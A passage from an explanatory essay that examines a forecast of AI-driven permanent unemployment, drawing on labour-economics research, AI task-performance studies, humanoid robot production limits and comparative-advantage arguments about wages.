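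They then used patents to trace where the new specialties came from. If a patent's text resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation perform, they classified it as automation. If it resembled what the occupation produces, they classified it as augmentation, meaning it makes the occupation's output better or more varied. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers. New job titles appeared in occupations with more augmentation, but automation did not produce them. The result held when the researchers looked only at innovation that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the result arose because growing occupations attracted more inventors.

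This weakens the comforting view that, historically, every machine that destroyed jobs also created some. New work came from a different kind of invention and from rising demand, which happened to arrive alongside automation. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced employment more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has not become better at creating it. They warned that their measures were too rough to settle this.

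New work also arrives slowly. MIT's summary of a follow-up study reports that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. That averages roughly 0.4 percentage points a year, so most people who changed occupation must have moved into existing kinds of work. People under 30 and people with advanced degrees were the most likely to get the new jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. The new jobs paid more than similar older ones, but the premium shrank as more people learned the skills. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work protects workers by creating scarce human expertise, and not just by adding jobs. That expertise would no longer be scarce if AI could acquire it at once.

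### How long people keep a new task

Lin's forecast depends on how soon after a new task appears a machine can do it. Suppose, for illustration, that new tasks amounting to 2 percent of all work appear every year, and that people do each one for 25 years before machines take it over. At any moment, people are then doing 25 years' worth of new tasks, or half of all work. If machines take over each task after two years instead, people are doing only 4 percent. To bring that back to half, new tasks would have to amount to 25 percent of all work each year.

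People also need time to learn new tasks. If training takes a year and AI masters the task in two, a worker who starts training on the first day gets one year of paid work. If AI can do the task from the beginning, nobody trains for it. Lin's argument therefore holds even if people keep wanting new things and inventors keep thinking of new products, as long as AI learns new tasks about as fast as people do and costs less.

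Current statistics can't show how close this is, because the AI exposure studies reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cover occupations that statisticians already list. An occupation that AI created last year would barely appear in such data, whether or not AI had since taken it over.

### Amodei's case that AI is different

Lin's employer has made the argument at greater length. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) began with farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, then threshing machines took over parts of the job and farmers did more of what was left. If machines do 90 percent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, and farmers' children went to work in factories. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low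 single-digit percentage now. Amodei thought AI might follow the same path but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

One of his reasons is the speed of AI progress. He wrote that in two years, models went from struggling to complete a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers at Anthropic. He conceded that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, because a labour market that adjusts slowly can still recover.

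He gave more weight to the breadth of what AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so graduates could enter the other two fields if a technology disrupted only one, but AI disrupts all three at once. It would also be good at the new jobs that normally appear after automation, which is why he called it "a general labor substitute for humans".

Amodei also thought AI was advancing from the bottom of the ability range to the top. In programming, Anthropic's models had gone from mediocre to very strong. People can retrain if a machine makes their skill obsolete, but they can't easily change their general intellectual ability, and he feared that those with less of it would become a very poorly paid or unemployed underclass. This would be a disaster for many people, but it supports Lin's claim about almost everyone only if AI goes on to surpass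 even the most able.

His last reason is that AI developers look for tasks their models can't do and train the next model to do them. Early image models drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for a permanent weakness, but developers soon fixed it. By contrast, a machine that makes widgets still needs someone to load the raw material. If loading takes 1 percent of the old effort, workers can keep their jobs by making a hundred times as many widgets.

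Lin's forecast depends on two parts of the argument, breadth and the filling of gaps. In the task model, breadth means that machines can do both the tasks near *I* and those near *N*, and the filling of gaps means that machines will soon do the few tasks they can't do yet. But Amodei's examples of gaps are mostly product flaws, which a developer can find by testing. A gap that exists because a client trusts a particular adviser, or because the law requires a human signature, won't close when the next model comes out.

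### Replies to Amodei

Some critics accept that AI will take over most tasks but deny that employment must fall in proportion. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* lists the assumption of a proportional fall first among errors about AI and jobs. Employment can hold up, as in the website example, until little is left for people to do. Amodei's farming story follows the same pattern. He also supported this view in May, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the economy copes well when technology makes it richer, since "things are flexible" and "tend to move". He referred to the paradox named after William Stanley Jevons, a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

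EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* objects to treating a job as a checklist. When a machine removes some tasks, the others may expand or new ones may appear within the same job, so a worker can take on new work without changing employer. The outcome depends on how the tasks are related. For instance, one task may be a bottleneck for all the others, or may be the reason only a trained person can do the job.

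In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compared two occupations that both seemed likely to disappear 40 years ago. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and compiled reports, while inventory clerks examined stock and computed prices. Computers took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerks' work and left the parts that required expertise. Accounting clerks' wages rose, but their numbers fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the expert parts, so more people could do the job, and employment rose while wages fell. Counting the automated tasks would not have revealed this difference. Neither outcome resembles the permanent unemployability Lin forecasts, but in both occupations computers left some work that only people could do.

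Autor has argued that people can influence the outcome. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026), he contrasted using AI in health care "to automate people's jobs away" with using it to let people with different levels of expertise do more. In a paper for The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson sorted technologies into five categories and judged only one, technologies that create new human tasks, to be unambiguously good for workers. But a hospital choosing between the two uses of AI will look at the cost, and if AI can do the nurse's new task as well as the old one, the hospital would be subsidizing the nurse's job by giving her the new task.

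These replies are convincing if AI does most of a job, but much weaker if it does all of that job and the next one too, as Lin predicted. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), made the same distinction. He said that if developers succeed in building general AI, the result won't be another Industrial Revolution, and labour itself may become "optional for the economy". Epoch's researchers found errors of judgement in the newest models, which is evidence that some bottlenecks remain in late 2026, though Amodei's argument implies that developers are already working on them.

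### What losing a job costs

Being forced to change jobs can do lasting harm, even when other work is available. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews the research. The classic American study, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), and later work show that earnings drop immediately after a layoff and can stay lower for more than a decade. Losses were larger in regions where employment was growing slowly. Davis and von Wachter found that losses lasted up to 20 years and were largest among people who had been with their employer longest. Other researchers found that laid-off workers had a higher risk of death.

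Older workers find the move harder. Farber found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. The findings on education conflict. Braga estimated that job loss cut the pay of people with a bachelor's degree by 20 percent and that of high-school dropouts by only 3 percent, whereas Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among the better educated in Sweden.

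The most relevant result for Lin's sequence is from Neffke and colleagues, who found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skills caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to jobs demanding less never did. If the second job lasts only "briefly", as Lin expected, even the workers who moved up would lose it before their earnings had recovered. In all these studies, workers looked for jobs in economies where most employers still needed people, so simultaneous displacement across many occupations would probably reduce each worker's earnings more.

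Retraining has helped some exposed workers. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took publicly funded American courses between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. Among those from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving to occupations that AI affects less. But employers were short of staff for much of the later period, and might be pickier about retrained clerks in a weak job market. Workers can also make this move only while the less affected occupations have openings.

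Manning and Aguirre tried to measure which workers could manage a move to a new job. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce, on workers' savings and age, the density of the local labour market and how well workers' skills transfer to other occupations. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of employment most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. Another 6.1 million, mostly secretaries, clerks and other administrative staff, were in occupations that scored in the bottom quarter.

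Those figures are more reassuring about one job move than about several. Across occupations, AI exposure had a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills, so much of exposed workers' apparent adaptability comes from their savings. People spend those savings while they are out of work and begin the next search with less. The skills score is higher for workers whose skills resemble those used in many other jobs, but if AI acquires those skills, it threatens those other jobs as well as the workers' current ones. Manning and Aguirre acknowledged that their index might fail if AI made whole skills redundant.

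### When another move stops paying

A worker could reach the end of the sequence while jobs were still available. In an invented example, retraining takes a year and costs $30,000. The worker lives on state support that year, as she would have without the course, and each new job pays $30,000 a year more than state support. A job therefore has to last more than a year to leave her better off. If machines learn faster each time, so that her successive jobs last eight years, four years, two years and half a year, the fourth job does not cover the cost of its course.

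| Move | Length of the new job | Extra income | Cost of retraining | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 years | $240,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Second | 4 years | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Third | 2 years | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Fourth | 6 months | $15,000 | $30,000 | −$15,000 |

The fourth move isn't worth making because the job won't last long enough, even though the wage is as high as ever and an employer would hire her. She has taken 17 years to get to this point, including three years of courses, so Lin's sequence could unfold slowly and still reach its end.

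She would probably stop earlier, because she couldn't know how long each job would last. If she thought the third job was as likely to disappear on her first day as to last two years, it would be worth one year's extra pay on average, which is the price of the course. She would also stop earlier if training raised her pay by less. At the gain of $12,000 a year that Hyman and colleagues measured, a $30,000 course takes two and a half years to pay for itself.

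She would keep retraining for longer if the training cost less. If an AI tutor cut the course to three months and $7,500, the six-month job would leave her $7,500 better off. If the government paid for the course, the fourth move would also be worthwhile for her, though taxpayers would spend $30,000 so that she could earn an extra $15,000. Some jobs need hardly any training, and whether she would end up permanently out of work depends on whether those jobs would pay enough to live on.

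### A rise across all tasks at once

In the example, jobs disappear one after another, so the worker has another job to move to each time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested whether AI progresses like that. They wrote realistic examples of 6,648 tasks, all at least partly text-based, from the US government's database of occupations and gave them to 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use the answer without editing it.

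In what the researchers call a crashing wave, a model does almost all tasks up to a certain length, fails at longer ones, and then suddenly masters those too when a new version comes out. In a rising tide, success declines only gently as tasks get longer, and each new model does somewhat better at everything. They measured this with the equation

log-odds of success = *α* + *β* log₁₀(*T*),

where *T* is the time a person needs for the task. A steep negative *β* means waves and a shallow one means a tide. They estimated *β* at −0.27. Starting from a 60 percent success rate, a task ten times longer brings the rate down to about 53 percent. Earlier work on software and research tasks by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, gave −1.08, which would bring it down to about 34 percent.

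AI models are improving quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed 88 to 97 percent of the time on most of the tasks by 2030, or 85 to 96 percent if success means work at least as good as an average employee's. Mertens and colleagues regarded these as fast-case estimates, because computing power may not keep growing at the same rate. But the newest models they tested date from late 2025, before most of the progress on the Remote Labor Index.

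AI's performance differs little between fields, which makes it harder for workers to escape automation by changing fields. Averaged over all 41 models, success ranged from 49.8 percent on legal tasks to 69.0 percent on the text-based part of installation and repair work. The study estimated that the best models were improving by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, which gives a rough idea of how much time an office clerk would gain by moving.

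| Destination | AI success rate | Gap from office work (63.9%) | Time for AI to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and libraries | 61.0% | 2.9 points | About 4 months |
| Management | 56.0% | 7.9 points | 9 to 12 months |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 8.3 points | 10 to 13 months |
| Legal work | 49.8% | 14.1 points | 17 to 21 months |

A year of retraining would use up most of the advantage, and few people could qualify for legal work in a year. Mertens and colleagues warned that workers may find it hard to protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that are currently harder for AI. Their results support Lin's use of "briefly" for moves from one desk job to another.

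They fit the rest of his sequence less well. If AI improves at everything together, jobs would probably change over one long period, and then many occupations would be in trouble at about the same time. Few people would have a second career in between. Workers might instead stay where they are while AI takes over a growing part of the job. Mertens and colleagues thought this likely for work that mixes writing with physical or personal tasks. The change could still feel sudden, because an employer who has to check every answer when AI is 70 percent reliable may stop checking at 97 percent, and many employers could reach that point within a few years of each other.

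Differences between employers could spread the losses out again. The researchers gave each model all the information it needed and asked for no more than 700 words, so they did not test whether it could find information in a firm's files or work with colleagues over several weeks. They also measured ability but not the adoption lag, which differs greatly between employers. A displaced clerk may therefore do better to look for an employer that is slow to adopt AI than for a difficult task. But those employers have limited vacancies, and they would be choosing from everyone the faster ones had let go.

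The remaining way out is to leave text-based work. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, and Manning and Aguirre gave child care as an example of an occupation with little exposure to AI that displaced clerks might enter. They pointed out that a large influx would change the prospects of existing workers. An occupation can therefore become precarious before any machine can do it, because so many people have no other work to move into.

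## Why robots and factories slow the change

A clerk who moves into physical work is safe only until a machine can do that work more cheaply. Lin thought this protection would last beyond 2027, because companies would first have to build billions of better robots. In ITHome's account on 凤凰网, he added that replacing people in the physical economy would also require automated factories and supporting facilities.

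### Robots at work in 2026

Many of the robots now at work are arms fixed to a factory floor. Factories had a record 5 million of these industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body (IFR, 2026). The number in operation grew by 9 percent, a rate that doubles it every eight years. Businesses also received almost 250,000 professional service robots, 24 percent more than in 2024. The largest group, 117,000 robots, moves goods in transport and logistics. American firms installed only 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 13,500 at carmakers, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). IFR (2026) estimates that Chinese firms installed about ten times as many as American firms.

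IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, which works out at roughly $30,000 per robot. A billion robots at that price would cost $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so cost alone would not prevent building them over a decade or two.

A robot arm that welds the same seam on every car can't make hotel beds, so the billions of robots in Lin's forecast would have to be much more versatile. Many companies are betting on humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people and can use the same stairs, doors and tools. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according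 to GDN Online (2026). Estimates for all of 2025 range from about 13,000 to 16,000. The lower figure comes from the research firm Omdia and was reported by Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Denain and Rivière (2026) calculated the higher one for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

Companies' targets are far higher than their deliveries.

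| Maker | Delivered | Target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All makers | 19,100 to 22,000 in the first half of 2026 | 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026; 500,000 by 2030 |
| UBTECH (China) | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 |
| Agility Robotics (US) | 150 to 500 a year | 10,000 a year |

Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American makers, each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025. AgiBot, the Chinese leader, took until the end of 2025 to make its first 5,000 robots and then made the next 5,000 in three months, according to Liao in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*. But Counterpoint Research put AgiBot's shipments for the first half of 2026 at 9,700. If the two counts are comparable, AgiBot shipped no more in the second quarter than in the first, so its growth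 may be less smooth than the totals suggest.

The research firms disagree about what the robots do. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, more than 60 percent of the half-year's shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19 percent to service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses thus received about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, based on the count of 19,100. Much of the difference probably comes from the word "commercial", which can cover dancing robots rented out for events. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging Lin's forecast, because they separate robots that could replace factory and warehouse workers from those used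 for entertainment.

### Dexterity, reliability and data

Denain and Rivière judged that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. The jobs Counterpoint lists as nearly ready are standardised ones in electronics factories and warehouses, such as carrying materials, sorting and inspection. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* says that robots still need better physical dexterity and spatial reasoning, and that robotics is advancing more gradually than chatbots have.

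Robot hands are a large part of the problem. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (the motorised units that move joints) in each hand, and every one adds cost and can break. Better software can sometimes make up for simpler hardware. Denain and Rivière gave the example of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose software performs high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Warehouse work may therefore be automated without humanlike hands, though a plumber has less choice about which objects to grip.

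Reliability limits the savings from a robot just as it does for office software. A robot that packs 800 boxes a shift with 99 percent accuracy makes eight mistakes that someone has to fix. If each takes five minutes, one person could handle the mistakes of about a dozen robots, and the warehouse would save most of its labour. A hospital could not tolerate a robot that made eight mistakes a shift when moving patients.

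Training data is scarcer for robots than for chatbots. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded how hard to squeeze a tomato or how a stuck drawer feels. Companies now use robots to collect this data. The Chinese maker Leju has placed its humanoids in data and training centres, and Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies as places where robots gather data as well as serve customers. Developers need data from many working robots to make robots useful, but few customers will buy many robots until they are useful. Broadly superhuman AI might reduce this problem by learning more from each recording or from simulations, which is one reason progress so far is an uncertain guide to progress after 2027.

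### Gears, factories and power

Even if the software suddenly became good enough, the supply of parts would limit how many humanoids could be built. Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a fairly simple humanoid with the world's output of each part. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring were plentiful. The shortage was in precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Six are planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Another four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes 2 million of these a year, which is also enough for 500,000 humanoids.

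Those limits assume that robot makers take the world's entire supply of reducers. But manufacturers can make more of them without the clean rooms that computer chips require. Denain and Rivière thought output could quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots soared. The top of that range would be enough for 15 million humanoids a year.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière considered six to nine months realistic in China with unlimited money. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and making a billion at that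 rate would take a century.

Electricity would not have been a serious obstacle by 2027, but it could become one later. If each robot drew 500 watts on average, including charging losses, a million robots would use half a gigawatt, about as much as one medium-sized power station produces. A billion would use around 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a seventh of the electricity the world generates, and the data centres running their software would add to that.

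Employers would then have to install the robots and satisfy safety rules. All About Industries' *Five IFR Trends* (2026) reports rising demands for safety and security as robots become more autonomous. A conventional arm works behind a fence, and a guard can stop it by cutting the power. A two-legged robot falls over without power, perhaps onto someone, so its makers need another way to make it safe around people. Sending 1,000 robots to 1,000 restaurants could also require 1,000 new layouts and 1,000 safety assessments, while sending them all to one warehouse requires one of each.

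### How long the doublings take

By mid-November 2026 there were roughly 60,000 humanoids in the world. This estimate is the sum of the 16,000 made in 2025, the 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, about 20,000 shipped since then if the year's total is on track to reach 50,000, and a few thousand older machines. Going from 60,000 to one billion takes log₂(1,000,000,000 / 60,000) ≈ 14 doublings.

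| Time for the number to double | Humanoids at the end of 2027 | Date of the billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 130,000 | Late 2040 |
| 6 months | 290,000 | Late 2033 |
| 3 months | 1.4 million | Spring 2030 |

Production of humanoids has doubled about every six months since 2022, so the bottom row requires twice the recent pace. Even at that pace, there would be only about one humanoid for every 2,500 of the world's 3.6 billion workers at the end of 2027. If every robot worked day and night and did as much as four people on ordinary shifts, together they would do the work of less than 0.2 percent of the workforce. An error in the starting figure hardly matters, because if there were half as many robots today, reaching the same total would take only one more doubling.

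The growth rate matters far more, and Denain and Rivière doubted that the recent rate was a reliable guide, since it is easier to go from 1,000 to 2,000 than from 500,000 to a million. They looked at how production responded when wars created sudden demand. Yearly growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold before the Second World War to 2.8-fold. For tanks, it rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with wartime money and urgency. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

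They then imagined that robots could do most manual work by the end of 2027, and that factories would spend much of 2028 expanding. Production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 looked clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, the billionth robot would appear in early 2037.

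The change may require fewer than a billion robots, and they do not all have to be humanoids. A driverless lorry replaces its driver, and a machine that runs all day can cover several shifts. If 2.4 billion people do mainly physical work and each robot does the work of four, 600 million robots would be enough. Needing 600 million instead of a billion saves less than one doubling. If each robot lasts five years, a fleet of that size also needs 120 million replacements every year, more than the number of vehicles the world's car industry makes.

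### An industrial explosion

All these estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière deliberately left out the possibility that superhuman AI would direct the expansion or that robots would build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar considered both in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they called a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They expected AI to transform research and other cognitive work first, and physical production to follow more slowly in three stages.

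In the first stage, people still do the manual work but AI tells them how. A mechanic with an earpiece and a camera could repair an unfamiliar machine without years of training, and an AI planner running around the clock could schedule a building site to the minute. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and a larger manual workforce would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar rounded to about 10 and thought possible within a few years.

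The extra manual workers would presumably include people whose desk jobs AI had taken. Such a move into manual work explains Lin's prediction of a brief second occupation much better than a move to another desk job does. An accountant might spend a few years assembling robots on an AI system's instructions, until robots could do the assembly.

In the second stage, robots run the factories. Today a company can buy more machines, but it needs people to operate them, and the population grows slowly. Robots remove that limit because factories can make more of them. If robot factories, together with their mines, power stations and suppliers, produce goods worth as much as the whole system each year, and their owners put all of it into expansion, the system doubles in a year. *The Industrial Explosion* gives an initial rate of about one doubling a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026),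 in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from standard data on American industry. Manufacturers usually become more efficient with experience, so later doublings could be faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes a case for doubling in a week and the limits natural resources might set. In the third stage, extremely small machines would build things with great precision.

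At one doubling a year, it would still take 14 years to go from 60,000 humanoids to a billion. But 60,000 may be the wrong starting point, because Davidson and Hadshar also counted other machinery that acts on the physical world. The car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and Denain and Rivière found that a humanoid takes only slightly more factory space than a car, so converting every car plant would provide enough space to make about 80 million humanoids a year. If AI direction then raised output even fivefold, the factories could make a billion in two and a half years. The conversion would be an enormous undertaking, and reducer output would have to grow hundreds of times over. Still, the world is closer to mass production than the number of existing humanoids suggests.

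The case for a tenfold increase is weaker than the case for eventual self-replication because it multiplies three guesses together. If they were 1.5, 2 and 1.5 instead of 2, 3 and 2, output would rise 4.5-fold instead of 12-fold. Better advice also does little for an operation that is waiting for a part, a licence or concrete to set. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, has made a similar objection about the economy as a whole. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports that he thought whatever remained unautomated, the "weak links", could hold back total growth. For robots in the late 2020s, reducers are an obvious weak link. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that superhuman engineers would design joints that need fewer reducers. That is plausible, but the new joints would take time to test and manufacture.

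None of this contradicts Lin's view of 2027, because the explosion begins only after AI has automated cognitive work, and Lin expected AI good enough for that at about the end of the year. But it does make the slow growth of robot fleets so far less reassuring than people might think. A billion robots by 2037 was already optimistic with human managers, but superhuman managers could conceivably reach that number in the early 2030s.

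### Could office jobs alone cause mass unemployment?

The slow rollout of robots protects only physical jobs, so Lin's reason covers just part of the labour market. AI could take over the work of accountants, programmers and customer-service staff without robots. Unemployment can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to robots, as it did when the United States shut much of its economy in the spring of 2020 and the rate rose by about eleven percentage points in two months.

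In the November 2026 figures, 6.9 million unemployed people make up 4.0 percent of the American labour force, so the labour force is about 172 million and 166 million people have jobs. Raising the unemployment rate by five points, to 9 percent, would require another 8.6 million unemployed people. That is 23 percent of the 37.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre placed in the quarter of employment most exposed to AI. Assuming roughly 40 percent of jobs are desk jobs, there are 66 million of them, and about one in eight would have to disappear in a year to produce that rise.

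Nine percent unemployment would be painful, but the rate reached 10 percent in 2009, after the financial crisis, and mass unemployment ought to mean something worse. In the last column of the table, half of the people who lose their jobs find other work by the end of the year and another 15 percent stop looking, so only 35 percent count as unemployed.

| Unemployment rate reached | Extra unemployed | Desk jobs lost if everyone stays unemployed | Desk jobs lost if 35 percent do |
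|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8.6 million | 13% | 37% |
| 14% | 17 million | 26% | 75% |
| 20% | 28 million | 42% | More than exist |

These sums leave out the effect on other businesses. Unemployed office workers spend less in restaurants and shops, which then dismiss staff. If one job elsewhere disappears for every two desk jobs lost, the loss of 5.7 million desk jobs would be enough to cause the five-point rise, assuming nobody finds new work. A fall in share prices or a wave of unpaid mortgages would raise unemployment further. Physical workers can therefore lose their jobs because of AI long before robots can replace them.

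Anthropic has considered that unemployment could rise first in offices. Mark reports that in one of its worst-case models, nearly 20 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. On the same round assumption, that is about 13 million people, or close to 8 percent of the labour force. The model is a scenario rather than a prediction, and 2030 is three years after the year Lin was asked about.

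Lin's conclusion that mass unemployment is very unlikely in 2027 depends on several assumptions besides a shortage of robots. One is that the AI available for most of that year will still leave gaps in most office jobs, as the tests of late 2026 suggest. Another is that most employers will take more than a year to reorganise around it. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, supports this second assumption. In the discussion with Furman that 赵 reported, he said that the range of tasks models can do by themselves doubles every four to seven months, but that large firms gain little until they pay to reorganise their data and give the models the right background information. Both assumptions seem reasonable over 13 months, and they support Lin's conclusion about 2027 more than the shortage of robots does.

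The slow spread of robots gives some support to a third assumption, that displaced office workers can find other work. Care homes, building sites and kitchens will still need people in 2027, but it is doubtful that they could hire enough of the displaced workers. An increase of 8.6 million unemployed people in a year is about 720,000 a month, and American hiring had already stalled by November 2026. The robot industry would not hire many of these workers either. Denain and Rivière estimated that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Suppliers would hire more, but even ten times as many jobs would employ less than a fifth of the 8.6 million.

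## Whether people could be priced out of work for good

Lin said that people would have "no hope of ever finding employment again". Slow employers and a shortage of robots can delay that outcome, but only until employers catch up and factories build enough robots. Whether people would be permanently unemployable therefore depends on what would happen if machines could do every kind of work. People could still have jobs then if they worked for low enough wages, if some customers wanted a person, or if the law required one.

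### The most an employer would pay

Imagine a machine and a person who write equally good reports. The machine costs *c* dollars an hour and writes *m* reports in that time, so each report costs *c*/*m*. A person who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *h* reports costs *w*/*h* per report. An employer who cares only about cost will hire the person only if *w*/*h* is no higher than *c*/*m*, which means

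highest wage = *c* × *h* / *m*.

If the machine writes ten reports an hour and costs $2 an hour, a person who writes one report an hour can earn at most 20 cents an hour. If other firms would pay $200 for the same hour of machine time, she can earn up to $20 an hour. Her maximum pay rises because the price of the machine's time has risen, although neither she nor the machine has become better or worse at writing.

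| Price of a machine-hour | Highest wage if the machine is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| $20 | $10 | $2 | $0.20 |
| $200 | $100 | $20 | $2 |

A faster machine lowers the limit only if its hourly price rises proportionally less than its speed. If a new model writes 20 reports an hour instead of ten, and firms will pay $400 an hour for it instead of $200, each report still costs $20, so the person can still earn $20.

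At today's prices, AI already sets a low limit on what a person can earn for some tasks. If an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 to produce a report, Anthropic charges $8 for the reading and $8 for the writing, or $16 in total. A person who needs four hours to write an equally good report can earn at most $4 an hour. If the agent's report also needs half an hour of checking by someone who is paid $60 an hour, and the person's report doesn't, the agent's report costs $46 and the limit rises to $11.50 an hour.

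Whether she takes the job depends on her reservation wage, the lowest wage at which she will work. Savings or a partner's income can raise it, and urgent bills can lower it. A legal minimum wage sets a floor she can't go below. If the minimum is $10 an hour and the machine limits her wage to $4, she has no job, even if she would accept $4. Without a minimum she could work for $4, but she would still be unemployable if she couldn't live on it.

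### Comparative advantage

The $20 wage is an example of comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something at a lower cost, counting the value of what one could have produced instead. Each hour the machine spends on reports costs $200 of other work, while an hour of the person's time costs very little because she has nothing better to do.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith used this principle to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. One of his examples is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

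Smith then imagined an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of a doctor's work, or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce in another job, which Smith assumed to be much less than $200.

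The doctor could charge at most $200, because that is what her appointment is worth to a patient. The wage formula gives a higher limit of $400, since her appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's and the AI's time costs $2,000. Pay is therefore limited by the value of the work to the customer as well as by the cost of the machine.

The example also requires a steady supply of engineering work worth $2,000. If there were enough computing power to do all of it, the next unit would go to medicine, where it earns $1,000, and later units would go to uses that earn less. Smith answered that no amount of AI would defeat his argument, because abundant AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. This shows that machine time will always have a price, but not that the price will be high. If the supply of machine-hours and the money people spend on them both grow a hundredfold, an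 hour costs the same as before.

Smith did not think the good outcome was guaranteed. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and motor vehicles still replaced them, because horses took up urban land and human care that people could use more profitably in other ways. AI and people both need energy. If energy were the only limit on computing power, owners of AI might bid up energy prices until people could not afford food. Smith doubted this would happen because computing power also depends on chips, which are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

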